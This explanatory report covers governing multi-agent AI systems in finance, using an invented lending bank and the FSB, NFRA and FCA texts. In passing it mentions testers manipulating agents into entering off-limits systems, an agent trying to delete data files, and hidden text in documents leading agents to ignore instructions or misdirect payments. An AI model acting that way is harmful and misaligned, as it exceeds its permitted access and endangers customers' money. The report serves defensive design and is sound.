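# Letting several AI agents work together in finance: divided responsibility and controlled exit

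## What it means for AI agents to work together in a financial firm

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and then acts through software tools, for example by searching a database, sending an email or instructing a payment. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents pass work, information or instructions to one another. In finance, they might share the handling of a loan application, an insurance claim or a payment. Many financial firms already use agents, mostly to support staff, and during 2026 regulators set out what they expect of firms that give agents more to do. In short, a firm must define what each agent does and name the people who answer for the result. It must also be able to stop, replace and retire the agents without harming customers or interrupting its own business.

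### Agents and fixed workflows

Long before AI agents existed, banks automated much of their paperwork with fixed workflows, in which programmers write down every step and branch in advance. If a loan application arrives without last year's accounts, the program follows a rule and puts it in a queue for a clerk. An agent given the goal of completing the file may take a different route each time, such as writing to the applicant, looking for the accounts in a public company register, or accepting a tax return instead.

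The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses a similar definition. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines agents as autonomous systems that can independently plan, reason and pursue a complex goal that involves several tasks.

Agents can go wrong in ways that a fixed workflow cannot, because they can attempt anything their tools allow, including steps that nobody programmed. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) includes a case, which the FSB describes, in which testers at a large life insurer could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems that were off limits to them, and one agent tried to delete data files.

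In practice, firms mix the two kinds of automation. A bank can keep its old workflow and use an agent for a single step, or it can let an agent plan freely but act only within preset rules. *The Mills Review*, prepared for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a move from systems that recommend actions to systems with the power to take them.

### A lending example and three arrangements

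Take an invented bank that lends to small businesses. A bakery asks it for £40,000 to buy an oven, and four agents handle the request:

- The document agent collects the bakery's accounts, bank statements and proof of identity, and extracts the figures.
- The credit agent assesses whether the bakery's income can cover the repayments.
- The fraud agent checks that the documents are genuine and that the receiving account belongs to the bakery.
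- The payment agent releases the money.

The orchestrator is the agent or program that assigns work to the other agents and collects their results. If it is an ordinary program, the bank can fix the order of work in code, so that no payment instruction goes out before the fraud check comes back. If it is an AI agent, a model plans the order of work, and the bank needs another safeguard to prevent a payment from going out too early.

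The bank could also connect the same four agents without an orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next, from documents to credit to fraud to payment. This is easy to follow, but an early mistake can affect every later step. If the document agent reads a turnover of £84,000 as £840,000, the credit agent will do a correct calculation on a wrong number, and the fraud agent may find nothing wrong because the document itself is genuine.

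The invented bank uses a central coordinator, the orchestrator, which receives every result. It can run the credit and fraud checks at the same time, compare the results and return an incomplete file to the document agent. But all four agents depend on the orchestrator, so a fault in it can misdirect them all at once.

Peers exchange messages directly, with no agent in charge. The fraud agent might ask the document agent for an original bank statement, or tell the payment agent to wait. This is flexible, but the number of pairs that can exchange messages grows quickly. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four agents have six pairs and ten have 45. The firm has to record every message if it wants to know later why it issued a loan.

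A diagram of any of these arrangements looks like an organisation chart, but the agents in it may not interpret instructions as junior staff would. The FSB once advised firms to think of AI as "synthetic employees", but dropped that advice from its final text in October 2026, according to 中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The FSB now reminds firms that AI does not reason as people do and may interpret a preset goal in unexpected ways. A loan officer told to "complete the file" knows that an estimate will not do where the form asks for audited accounts, but the bank cannot assume that the document agent knows this.

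### One firm's agents and agents of different owners

All the agents in the lending example belong to one bank, which sets their permissions, can read their records and can switch them off. When agents with different owners interact, no single owner has this control over all of them, although people call both situations "multi-agent".

The baker may deal with the firm through a personal AI agent that fills in the loan application or instructs the repayments. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA wants firms to prepare for customers who use agents. A firm should work out how to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

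Agents also interact in markets, where no orchestrator coordinates them and no single owner can stop them all. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, examined in November 2026 what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. It warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility and strains on liquidity.

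A simulation from the Wharton business school shows how this could happen without any plan to collude. Trading programs that never communicated could still drift into manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one another's moves, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. Checking each firm's agents separately may therefore miss the problem, though a simulation cannot show how often it would occur in real markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions.

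### What firms use in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from the UK. The Bank of England and the FCA ran their fourth survey of AI in the industry and published the results on 26 October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to do so within a year. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown by degree of freedom:

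| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent. Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms.

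Productivity and coding agents were the most common types. About 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. For the most sensitive work (executing trades, initiating payments, approving outcomes for customers), no more than 9% of firms had agents in use or planned for the coming year. The invented bank, whose payment agent releases money, is therefore well ahead of ordinary practice. According to 凤凰网, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater are among the large trading firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

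The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The gap between 93% and 2% is probably due largely to different definitions of "autonomy". An agent that sends a routine reminder under a preset rule acts without a person, so one survey may count it as autonomous, while another may count only agents that start actions themselves. The UK figures are more useful here because they separate degrees of autonomy.

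The trade association techUK points to fraud detection by agents in live contact centres. In *Agents of Change* (2026), it insists that the deployments it documents are production systems, not pilots. A trade association has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits a survey in which nearly half the firms let agents act within rules.

None of these figures shows how many firms let agents hand work to one another. A firm with a coding agent in one department and a customer-service agent in another doesn't have a multi-agent system unless the two exchange work. The UK numbers are also self-reported, and the Bank and the FCA present them as evidence about the participants, not a full picture of the industry. They suggest that agents are common but that agents with real power over money are rare.

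### The official texts

Three sets of official texts recur in what follows, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

The FSB consulted on its sound practices from 10 June 2026 and published the final report on 15 October. It contains 12 voluntary practices, four on organisation-wide governance and eight on managing AI over its life. The FSB called them a "menu" in the June text, and DIGIT confirms that the final version is not a binding international standard. The final text is firmer on agents than the draft. 金融界's *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, attributes the change to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the technology's particular risks. The final text adds that firms should set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, which The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more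 human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) also reports.

China's National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which supervises banks and insurers, issued its *Guiding Opinions on the Safe Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of 32 measures, on 18 June 2026. The document is administrative, not a statute, and contains no scale of fines. But it carries more weight than the FSB's menu, because the NFRA words many of the measures as requirements and instructs its supervisors to correct weak implementation and punish violations. Institutions may explore agents "prudently". Credit approval and the movement of funds count as high-risk applications, which need the approval of the institution's own risk management committee, so the invented bank would need that approval at least twice.

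The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice. These examples help firms apply the existing regulatory framework to AI, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins relayed in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

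A British bank may ignore an example of good practice if it has a better method, but the underlying rules are legally binding. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, named two of these rules in an interview that appears in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The senior managers regime lets the FCA hold individual executives responsible, and the Consumer Duty obliges firms to put customers' interests first.

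### The two conditions and the four kinds of exit

Of these texts, the NFRA's document states the condition of divided responsibility most plainly. The NFRA holds whoever uses AI responsible for it, and requires institutions to make clear how work, powers and duties are divided among everyone involved. Institutions must set the limits of what the AI does, decide which systems and data it may access, and define the duties of the staff around it, so that responsibility can be traced through the whole process. The FCA reaches a similar position from British law. By Albu's account, the firm and its senior managers stay responsible whether they built the system or bought it. Dividing the work on a loan among four agents therefore doesn't reduce the bank's responsibility or transfer any of it to the software.

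Controlled exit is the harder condition to define, because "exit" can mean four things. The NFRA alone uses the word in two places, for the last stage in the life of an AI application, after maintenance and evaluation, and alongside emergency shutdown, where institutions must set the conditions for withdrawing a model.

**Stopping an agent** means it takes no further action for now. Suppose the payment agent sends the bakery its £40,000 twice. The bank halts the agent within minutes, but the agent's credentials, permissions and stored memory remain, and the bank can restart it after a repair.

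**Handing work back to people** means that staff take over what the agent was doing. Stopping the agent does not achieve this by itself. If no loan officer knows how to open the half-finished files, lending stops too. For this reason, the NFRA asks for a backup system or a manual process behind high-risk applications. Staff can also take over work while every agent keeps running, as when the credit agent passes one unusual loan application to a person.

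**Retiring an agent**, or decommissioning it, is permanent. The bank removes the agent's credentials and permissions and deals with its stored memory. If the bank only stops the agent, it may still hold a working key to the payment system. An intruder could use that key, and so could the agent if someone carelessly restarted it.

**Leaving a supplier** means changing the company that provides the model or platform the agents run on, while the agents' jobs continue. This can take months, even if the bank can stop its agents in seconds. If the invented bank runs all four agents and the orchestrator on one company's model, leaving that company affects every step of every loan, including the fraud check meant to catch the other agents' mistakes. Firms in the UK survey already depend considerably on suppliers. According to DIGIT, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly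 material, and the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

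## What must be approved before a group of agents goes live

Before the invented bank lets its four agents handle real loans, someone with the authority to refuse should know what each agent can do, how much damage it could cause and how well the group works together. A bank that followed both the NFRA's measures and the FSB's sound practices would register the agents, rate the use, test it, obtain approval, set limits and repeat some of these steps after every important change. Neither body prescribes that exact order. The FSB's June draft describes a seven-stage life cycle, from inception to retirement, but lets firms choose their own.

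### Registering the agents

An agent inventory is a firm's register of its agents, their owners, permissions and status. The NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* (2026) require institutions to keep a list of their AI applications but do not specify what each entry must contain. The FSB's June draft suggests items to include, and the table applies some of these to the bank's payment agent.

| Item in the record | Invented entry for the payment agent |
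|---|---|
| Approved and prohibited uses | Releases approved business loans; may not change a recipient's account details |
| Underlying model and its origin | A supplier's language model, adapted by the bank |
| Materiality and risk | High on both |
| Person responsible | Head of lending operations |
| Dependencies | Orchestrator, credit agent, fraud agent, supplier |
| Tools the agent can use | Payment system; loan ledger, to read only |
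| Test findings | One duplicate payment, since repaired and retested |
| Stage and status | Pilot, for loans of up to £10,000 |

The register's entry on dependencies is especially useful for a group of agents. If the bank replaces the credit agent, the entry shows that the payment agent relies on it and needs retesting too.

Some large international banks use dedicated software to keep a central inventory that tracks approvals and shows which models depend on one another. The FSB also found that some banks with less AI use spreadsheets. Where a bank reuses the same agent in several departments, it may record the risks of each agent and of each use. In the most developed version of this, called agent "certification", the bank reviews an agent, approves it for use within defined boundaries and records those boundaries in the inventory.

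If the document agent is certified to read company accounts, the bank's leasing department could reuse it for that purpose without starting the approval from scratch, but could not use it to read medical reports. The certificate doesn't show that the agent will work properly with the department's other agents, so the new combination still needs its own test.

### Rating the use by materiality and risk

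The next step is to decide how much scrutiny the use deserves. The FSB distinguishes between materiality and risk. Materiality is how important an AI use is to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal duties, including those to customers. Risk is the harm the use could cause to the firm or its customers.

An agent can score low on materiality and high on risk. For example, the bank might add a fifth agent to rename and sort scanned files. Lending would continue if this agent stopped working, so it is not very material. But if it can open every customer's file and delete documents, it could do serious harm. A bank that rated only the importance of the task would approve this agent with little scrutiny.

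The FSB's draft highlights the agent's autonomy, capabilities and complexity, its access to systems and sensitive data, and the range of actions it can take. The NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* name five factors for grading an application: the importance of the business scenario, the scale of use, the effect on customers, the degree of reliance on the model and the model's complexity. These overlap with the FSB's factors but do not include access to systems, so a bank that used only the NFRA's list could grade the file-sorting agent too low.

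Neither text gives a score or threshold. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large banks and other market participants, replied to the FSB's draft in July. GFMA (2026) noted that the FSB uses "materiality" throughout but doesn't define it in the glossary. It asked the FSB to confirm that firms are best placed to develop their own measure, and to make clear that adding AI to an existing process does not automatically make the process riskier. The latter request is reasonable, since people also misread accounts. But if each firm chooses its own measure, two banks could rate identical agents differently, and a firm in a hurry has a reason to choose the lower rating.

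### The uses that need committee approval in China

For the most sensitive uses, the NFRA removes much of this discretion. Under Article 16 of the *Guiding Opinions*, institutions must treat a generative AI application as high-risk if it involves any of the following:

- transactions that move funds
- valuing assets
- approving credit
- insurance underwriting or the settlement of claims
- risk management
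- similar areas, since the list is open-ended

The institution's risk management committee must also approve, before use, each generative AI application that directly concerns customers' interests and directly affects whether a financial contract is made.

In the Chinese sentence, "generative" applies to the whole list. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, and includes the language models that today's agents run on. The English translation that the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer posted with the text in June applies the word only to the last group, so any AI used in approving credit would seem to need the committee's consent. Under the Chinese wording, an old statistical credit score does not automatically fall under Article 16, but the bank must still grade it by the five factors and may end up treating it just as strictly.

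The list covers the invented bank's credit and payment agents, and probably its fraud agent, which falls under risk management. The document agent only reads papers, but the credit agent's decisions depend on its figures. The NFRA regulates applications in a business scenario and does not say whether a committee may treat several agents as one application. The committee would see more clearly how the agents affect one another from a single file on the whole lending process than from four separate files.

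Before the agents go live, the institution must obtain the committee's approval and assess the generative model itself for effectiveness, security and compliance. A model from outside must also have completed filing with China's internet regulator. Institutions that use generative AI in high-risk applications or in services to the public must report this to the NFRA or its local office, but the text does not require the NFRA's permission.

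The NFRA also limits what the committee can approve. In high-risk uses, it allows a technology that is hard to explain only as an aid, and a person must make the final decision. The bank's committee could not let a credit agent grant loans alone if nobody could adequately explain its decisions.

The FSB has no comparable list and names no committee that must give approval. GFMA would probably resist such a requirement, since it wants boards to concentrate on strategy, risk appetite and accountability and leave technical approval of models to others. The Chinese rule partly allows for this, because specialists can examine the model while the committee decides whether the bank should use it for lending.

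### Why each agent can pass and the group still fail

The committee will want test results, but these can easily mislead if the bank tests each agent separately. Suppose the document agent leaves a field blank when it finds no figure for the bakery's existing debts. Its testers count that as correct because the agent invented nothing. The credit agent's testers give it only complete files, and it calculates every repayment correctly. When the two agents work together, the credit agent treats the blank as zero debt, and the bank approves a loan that the bakery may be unable to repay.

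A 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, addresses this problem for organisations that control all the agents involved, as the invented bank does. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI model behind most agents. The report's central argument is that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe collection of agents. It identifies six ways in which a group can fail, to which the lending example adds some substance:

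- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's mistake spreads through the work of the others, as a misread turnover would.
- Communication between agents fails when they lose or misread information, as with the blank field.
- Monoculture collapse occurs when agents share the same or similar models and therefore fail in the same way at the same time.
- Conformity bias leads agents to reinforce one another's mistakes. The fraud agent might drop a well-founded doubt because the other agents have already treated the file as sound.
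- A deficient theory of mind means that an agent misjudges what another agent knows or is trying to do. The payment agent may assume that the fraud agent has seen a changed account number when it has not.
- Mixed motives arise when each agent pursues its own target and the overall result suffers. If the bank rewards speed in the document agent and caution in the fraud agent, they may send the same file back and forth for days.

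The list is useful mainly for designing tests, because a tester can try to provoke each failure. It does not show how often any of these failures happens in a bank.

JPMorgan Chase gave similar advice in its reply to the FSB. The bank recommends that firms test the whole workflow, including how agents use tools, retrieve information, use their memory and interact with other agents, databases and company systems. For riskier uses, it recommends that testers also try to push an agent beyond its purpose or authority. It also recommends examining important intermediate steps as well as the final result. An agent has still failed if it reaches the right decision on the bakery but searches the records of 5,000 unrelated customers to get there.

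### How small errors add up

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a chain of good agents can disappoint. Take a loan that goes through five steps, one for the orchestrator and one for each of the four agents. Each step is right 98% of the time, errors occur independently of one another, and nobody catches them. The chance that all five steps are right is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

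If five steps are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, about 90.4% of loans go through without an error. With ten such steps, the share falls to 81.7%. To get 99% of loans right over five steps, the bank would need each step to be right about 99.8% of the time.

Checks help a great deal. Suppose the bank checks every step, and the check catches and corrects 80% of the errors. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, because one fifth of the errors get through. The result for the chain is then:

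0.996⁵ ≈ 0.980

About 20 in 1,000 loans now come out wrong. A single check at the end that caught 80% of the faulty loans would do about as well, leaving 19 in 1,000 wrong. It would have to come before the payment agent acts, because an error is harder to deal with once the money has gone. The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which a check holds up a good loan.

All this depends on the agents making mistakes independently, which is a poor assumption if the bank builds them on one model. They would then share its training and many of its blind spots. If the model tends to misunderstand the accounts of seasonal businesses, the document agent may misread an ice-cream seller's figures, the credit agent may draw the wrong conclusion from them, and the fraud agent may see nothing odd.

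Shared errors do not always make the first calculation worse. In the extreme case, all five steps would fail on the same 2% of loans, and 98% of loans would come out right even without a check. The trouble is that a check built on the same model is likely to miss these errors too. Suppose that half of all errors come from blind spots that the checker shares, so that it catches none of them, and that it catches 80% of the rest. It now catches only 40% of errors overall. Each step goes wrong 1.2% of the time, and the chain gives:

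0.988⁵ ≈ 0.941

About 59 in 1,000 loan decisions are now wrong, three times as many as the bank expected. The errors are also spread unevenly across types of business, so a 94% success rate could mean that nearly every bakery gets a sound decision while nearly every ice-cream seller gets a bad one.

The bank should measure the checker on mistakes its agents have actually made, because errors that testers plant may be easier to spot. It should also break down the results by customer type. Using a different model for the checker than for the agents may help, although models trained on similar material can still share some weaknesses.

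### Testing in stages

No test before release can fully reproduce real lending. Reid and colleagues therefore propose testing in stages, each closer to real use and with somewhat more at stake. Along the way, they would gather evidence from simulations, records of how agents have behaved, benchmarks (standard tasks that allow comparison) and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. If different methods give the same result, the bank has more reason to trust it.

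For the invented bank, the stages might look like this:

1. The agents process invented loan applications in a closed environment. Some files contain forged accounts or hidden text that tells an agent to ignore its instructions.
2. They process old loan files, and the bank compares their decisions with those of its loan officers and with what happened to the loans.
3. They work on new applications alongside staff, but the bank disconnects the payment agent from the payment system.
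4. They handle real loans of up to £10,000, and a person approves every payment.
5. The bank raises the limit in steps if the results remain good.

The second stage cannot test all of the credit agent's decisions. The old files show whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants the bank turned down would have. If the agent would have accepted some of those applicants, the bank cannot tell from the files whether the agent was right.

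The number of test cases also matters. If 300 representative loans go through without error, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass such a test only about 5% of the time. That may be enough for a pilot with small loans, but it is weak evidence for approving an agent that will release thousands of payments a week. It also provides little information about rare events, such as two agents receiving the same instruction during a system failure.

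The FSB's June draft also supports a gradual approach, with staged approvals that move from supervised experiments in controlled environments to pilots and then deployment. It distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets its specification, from validation, which confirms that it works as intended in realistic conditions. The document agent in the example would pass verification if its specification said "leave unknown fields blank". Validation of the whole process should reveal that the credit agent misinterprets the blank. Testing remains in the final text, whose ninth practice, according to DIGIT's summary, calls on firms to test, assess and monitor their AI regularly.

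Some regulators run programmes in which firms can carry out such tests. Since 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has run a sandbox, or controlled test environment, for generative AI, giving participating banks supervisory guidance, technical support and computing power. In the UK, the FCA runs the Supercharged Sandbox for early experiments and AI Live Testing for AI that is ready or nearly ready for real customers. The FCA's October collection of good practice and "areas for improvement" draws on both programmes, its supervision and its contacts with industry. Its examples therefore come partly from firms that volunteered to test with a regulator, which may well be more careful than average. The examples can show a bank what careful testing looks like, but following them does not mean the regulator has approved the bank's own agents.

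### What the approval should fix in place

The bank's committee should approve a particular arrangement of lending agents, including the versions of the agents, the models and tools they use, the order of their work, the type of customer and the largest loan. The same decision should set the limits on each agent's permissions and the conditions for stopping it. If testing covered only loans of up to £50,000 to British companies, the approval should not extend to a £300,000 loan to a foreign company.

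Even a precise approval can become outdated. The FSB advises firms to reassess materiality at regular intervals and at milestones, such as a decision to extend a use to critical operations. Firms often start by using AI for less important work and expand its use as they become comfortable with it. Without a fresh review, an agent that a bank approved for sorting enquiries could end up helping decide who gets a loan.

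For the invented bank, the following changes should reopen the approval at least in part:

- The supplier updates the model, or the bank changes an agent's instructions.
- The bank adds an agent or gives an existing one a new tool.
- The agents start serving new types of customer or handling larger sums.
- Monitoring reveals an incident, a near miss or a steady decline in performance.

Model updates need particular attention when all the agents run on one model, because a single change by the supplier can alter every agent's behaviour at once. The FSB's draft suggests that firms track versions of their instructions and systems so they can return to an earlier one. If the supplier controls the versions and the firm cannot easily go back, the contract should require the supplier to provide timely information. The NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* call for better records of model development, changes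 and training, and for institutions to keep logs for at least the duration of the related business, such as five years for a five-year loan.

Periodic reviews may still be too slow. GFMA argues that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose effective capabilities can change afterwards, and it asked the FSB to cover continuous monitoring of running agents and audits of their multi-step work. JPMorgan told the FSB that an agent may choose its actions only as it carries out a task, so firms should consider authorising each action of a riskier agent when the agent attempts it. The committee's approval would then define what the agents may do, and software would check every attempt against it.

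### What the industry asked for and what the FSB changed

In their replies, JPMorgan and GFMA accept most of the FSB's approach but worry mainly that supervisors will turn suggestions into fixed demands. JPMorgan told the FSB that agents differ in autonomy, access and impact, so no single set of controls suits them all. GFMA asked the FSB to present the case studies, detailed documentation and inventories kept in dedicated software only as examples. It also wanted a lighter process for low-risk uses, in which a business department could test and monitor its own AI without the usual checks by a separate risk function.

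Both organisations have an interest in flexibility because their firms would bear the cost of stricter demands. Their letters should not count as two independent opinions, since some sentences on agents are almost identical and JPMorgan says it supports many of the trade associations' comments. The lighter testing they request is sensible for a tool that summarises meetings, but more dangerous for something like the file-sorting agent, which a department could easily call low-risk because the task is dull.

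The FSB gave the industry part of what it wanted. According to DIGIT, firms can adapt the final practices to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. Both letters had also objected to the "synthetic employees" advice, which the FSB dropped, on the grounds that firms should concentrate on the controls they need, such as the ability to trace an agent's actions. The warning that replaced it matters more for testing, because a bank that assessed the credit agent like a new loan officer, with an interview and a few sample files, could miss mistakes that no loan officer would make.

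However, the final text takes a firmer line on agents, including a call for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses, The Express Tribune reports. The third practice still includes appropriate records of AI use, and the FSB added further considerations on documentation, transparency and suppliers.

The objection about suppliers is the hardest to resolve. According to GFMA, most of the large language models that financial firms use come from a few providers that do not share their training data, testing methods or validation data. A bank can test how such a model behaves in its own lending process, but it cannot examine how the supplier tested it or easily tell which weaknesses two models have in common. GFMA asked the FSB to accept other controls where this information is missing, and JPMorgan wanted policymakers to set minimum standards for suppliers. The FSB's practices are voluntary,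 so they cannot force a supplier to disclose anything. Until a regulator with power over suppliers requires disclosure, or the bank negotiates better terms, its risk committee will have to decide without that information.

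## Dividing tasks, permissions and checks among the agents

In this example, the pilot is over and the bank's committee has approved the four lending agents for loans of up to £50,000. The bank still has to keep each agent to its role. Writing "the credit agent assesses applications" doesn't stop that agent from doing anything else. To enforce the role, the bank gives the agent its own identity, connects it only to the tools and data it needs, and runs software that blocks everything else.

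### Identity, access and authority

If all the agents logged in through one shared account, the bank's records would not show which of them had changed a figure, and the bank could not block one agent without blocking the rest. The draft *Financial AI agent applications collaboration guide*, which Industrial Bank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Huawei wrote for Chinese financial firms, therefore recommends a unique digital identity for every agent. The guide is a proposed industry document and is not binding, but it describes in some detail how the agents in a group should deal with one another.

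In practice, an agent's identity is a digital credential that it presents with each request. The credential shows which agent's credential was used, but not whether that agent is working properly. An agent that has followed instructions hidden in a forged bank statement still presents a valid credential.

A bank can issue credentials to its own agents more easily than to those its customers bring. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents because the banks struggle to tell what the customer has authorised. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly that this is the right decision until agents carry verifiable proof of their identity and permissions.

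The next control after identity is least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the data and tools its task needs. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), the regulator of Dubai's international financial centre, distinguishes an agent's capability, its access and its intended authority. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The model behind the credit agent can probably write a payment instruction, but it has access to payments only if the bank has connected it to the payment system. That access would be dangerous because it would exceed the agent's authority, which is only to assess loans.

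The DFSA paper also asks whether firms control intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. A payment agent allowed to pay out approved loans could pay out the same loan twice, and each payment would be a permitted action.

Agents can also start sub-agents. For example, the document agent might hand a 200-page set of accounts to a temporary helper. The FSB's June draft extends least privilege to sub-agents, as the Chinese technology supplier DCITS notes in its reply to the FSB, *Response to Consultation*. A sensible rule is to give a sub-agent only those of its parent's permissions that its own task requires. The helper could then read the accounts for ten minutes but could not open other customers' files or change the loan record.

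When a payment agent starts sub-agents, the bank needs to count all their payments against one shared spending limit. Otherwise, an agent that may release £200,000 a day could start five sub-agents, each with a copy of that limit, and the six could together release £1.2 million a day.

### A permission table for the lending agents

The Chinese draft guide recommends a permission matrix that sets out what each agent may do in each business setting. If an agent's role changes, the system should withdraw its old permissions automatically. A simple version for the invented bank could look like this:

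| Agent | May read | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Status and results of each loan file | Assign work, return incomplete files | Change results, approve loans, release money |
| Document agent | The applicant's papers | Enter figures in the loan file | Change figures after the credit decision |
| Credit agent | Loan file, credit history | Record a decision on loans of up to £50,000 | Change papers or account details, release money |
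| Fraud agent | Original papers, account ownership records | Clear or hold a file | Approve credit, release money |
| Payment agent | Approved amount and cleared account | Request one payment per loan | Change the amount or account, approve loans |

The four specialist agents take instructions only from the orchestrator, which the draft guide calls the central mode. For loan approvals, the guide suggests a fixed sequence instead, because the steps are clear in advance. Using an ordinary program as the orchestrator lets the bank combine central control with a fixed sequence. The guide also advises firms to verify where each instruction came from and whether anyone has altered it, so that a malicious intermediary cannot insert a false task.

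The orchestrator is the weak point in this table. It has no payment tool, but it can instruct an agent that has one. If the payment agent acted on an unverified message that a loan was approved, a faulty orchestrator could still trigger a payment. The credit and fraud agents should therefore write their decisions directly into the loan ledger under their own identities, and the orchestrator should have read-only access to these entries.

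Segregation of duties is an old banking rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. Suppose hidden text in a set of accounts leads the credit agent to approve a bad loan and try to send the money to a stranger. The agent has no payment tool, and even if it finds the payment system's address, the system rejects its credential. It can ask the orchestrator to arrange a payment, but the account number comes from the fraud agent's entry, which the credit agent can't change. The bank may still make a bad loan, but the money goes to the applicant's verified account.

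This protection is weaker if the same hidden text can also mislead the fraud agent, or if one developer can edit both agents' instructions. The bank should therefore also apply the rule to the staff who configure the agents. Someone also needs to review the whole table. Certavixx Technologies, a supplier that replied to the FSB's consultation, warned that model risk, cyber, data and other teams each see one component, while nobody is responsible for the authority delegated to the whole system.

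### One payment through the tool gateway

The bank enforces the table with a tool gateway, software through which every agent action must pass and which can refuse it. A useful order for its checks comes from Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a consultant's briefing for organisations that receive requests from customers' agents. Loosemore would have them check who sent the request, then what the person behind it allowed, and then their own limits. The organisation either acts and issues a receipt, or refuses and gives a reason. Inside the bank, the bakery's £40,000 could go through the same checks with a few additions:

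1. The payment agent asks to release £40,000 for the bakery's loan. The gateway checks that the agent's credential is genuine and still valid.
2. The gateway looks up whether this agent may use the payment tool. A request from the credit agent would end here.
3. The gateway fetches the loan record itself and compares the amount and account with the request. The record must contain a credit approval and a fraud clearance from two different identities, as well as a person's approval where the bank requires one.
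4. The gateway checks the bank's limits, here £50,000 per loan and £200,000 a day.
5. It checks whether anyone has already requested a payment for this loan, and reserves the loan number.
6. If everything is in order, the gateway sends the instruction to the payment system, records it and returns a receipt. Otherwise it refuses and gives the orchestrator a reason.

The fifth step prevents the duplicate payment from the earlier example. The gateway has to reserve the loan number immediately, because otherwise it could find no earlier payment for either of two identical requests that arrive together. In the last step, the gateway uses a payment-system key that the payment agent never has access to, so an intruder who takes over the agent can't bypass the gateway.

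The draft guide similarly recommends that agents should not make transfers or sign contracts themselves, but only submit requests for the responsible business system to approve. It also recommends that they should not connect directly to the firm's databases.

The gateway cannot check whether the loan is a good idea. If the credit agent has mistaken a blank field for zero debt, the approval is still genuine, the account is correct and all six steps succeed. Only a test of the whole process would reveal the mistake. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, told Daly that such tests should include unexpected paths.

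### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

It would take less effort to write these rules into the agents' prompts, the instructions the model reads before it starts work. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, compared the two methods at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander. They generated 300 artificial banking cases, each with an amount, a risk score, a measure of how complete the file was, and up to five warning flags, such as one for sanctions. An older open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, conditionally approve, escalate, defer or decline each case and explain why.

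In the first arrangement, the model received the bank's policy as text and interpreted it alone. The second added four mechanisms that ran outside the model. The main one was a set of hard gates written in code. For example, the code declined cases with both a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, and escalated amounts above $1 million if the risk score exceeded 0.7. It also deferred nearly empty files before the model saw them, and overruled the model if a file was less than 30% complete. The other three mechanisms rejected thin explanations, drew up the possible decisions without the model, and fixed the random numbers before scoring so that the model couldn't exploit them.

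The researchers then repeated the test under harder conditions, including one with information missing from the files:

| Result | Prompt only | Prompt and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, normal files | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Deferrals with inadequate reasons, normal files | 27.3% | 7.4% |
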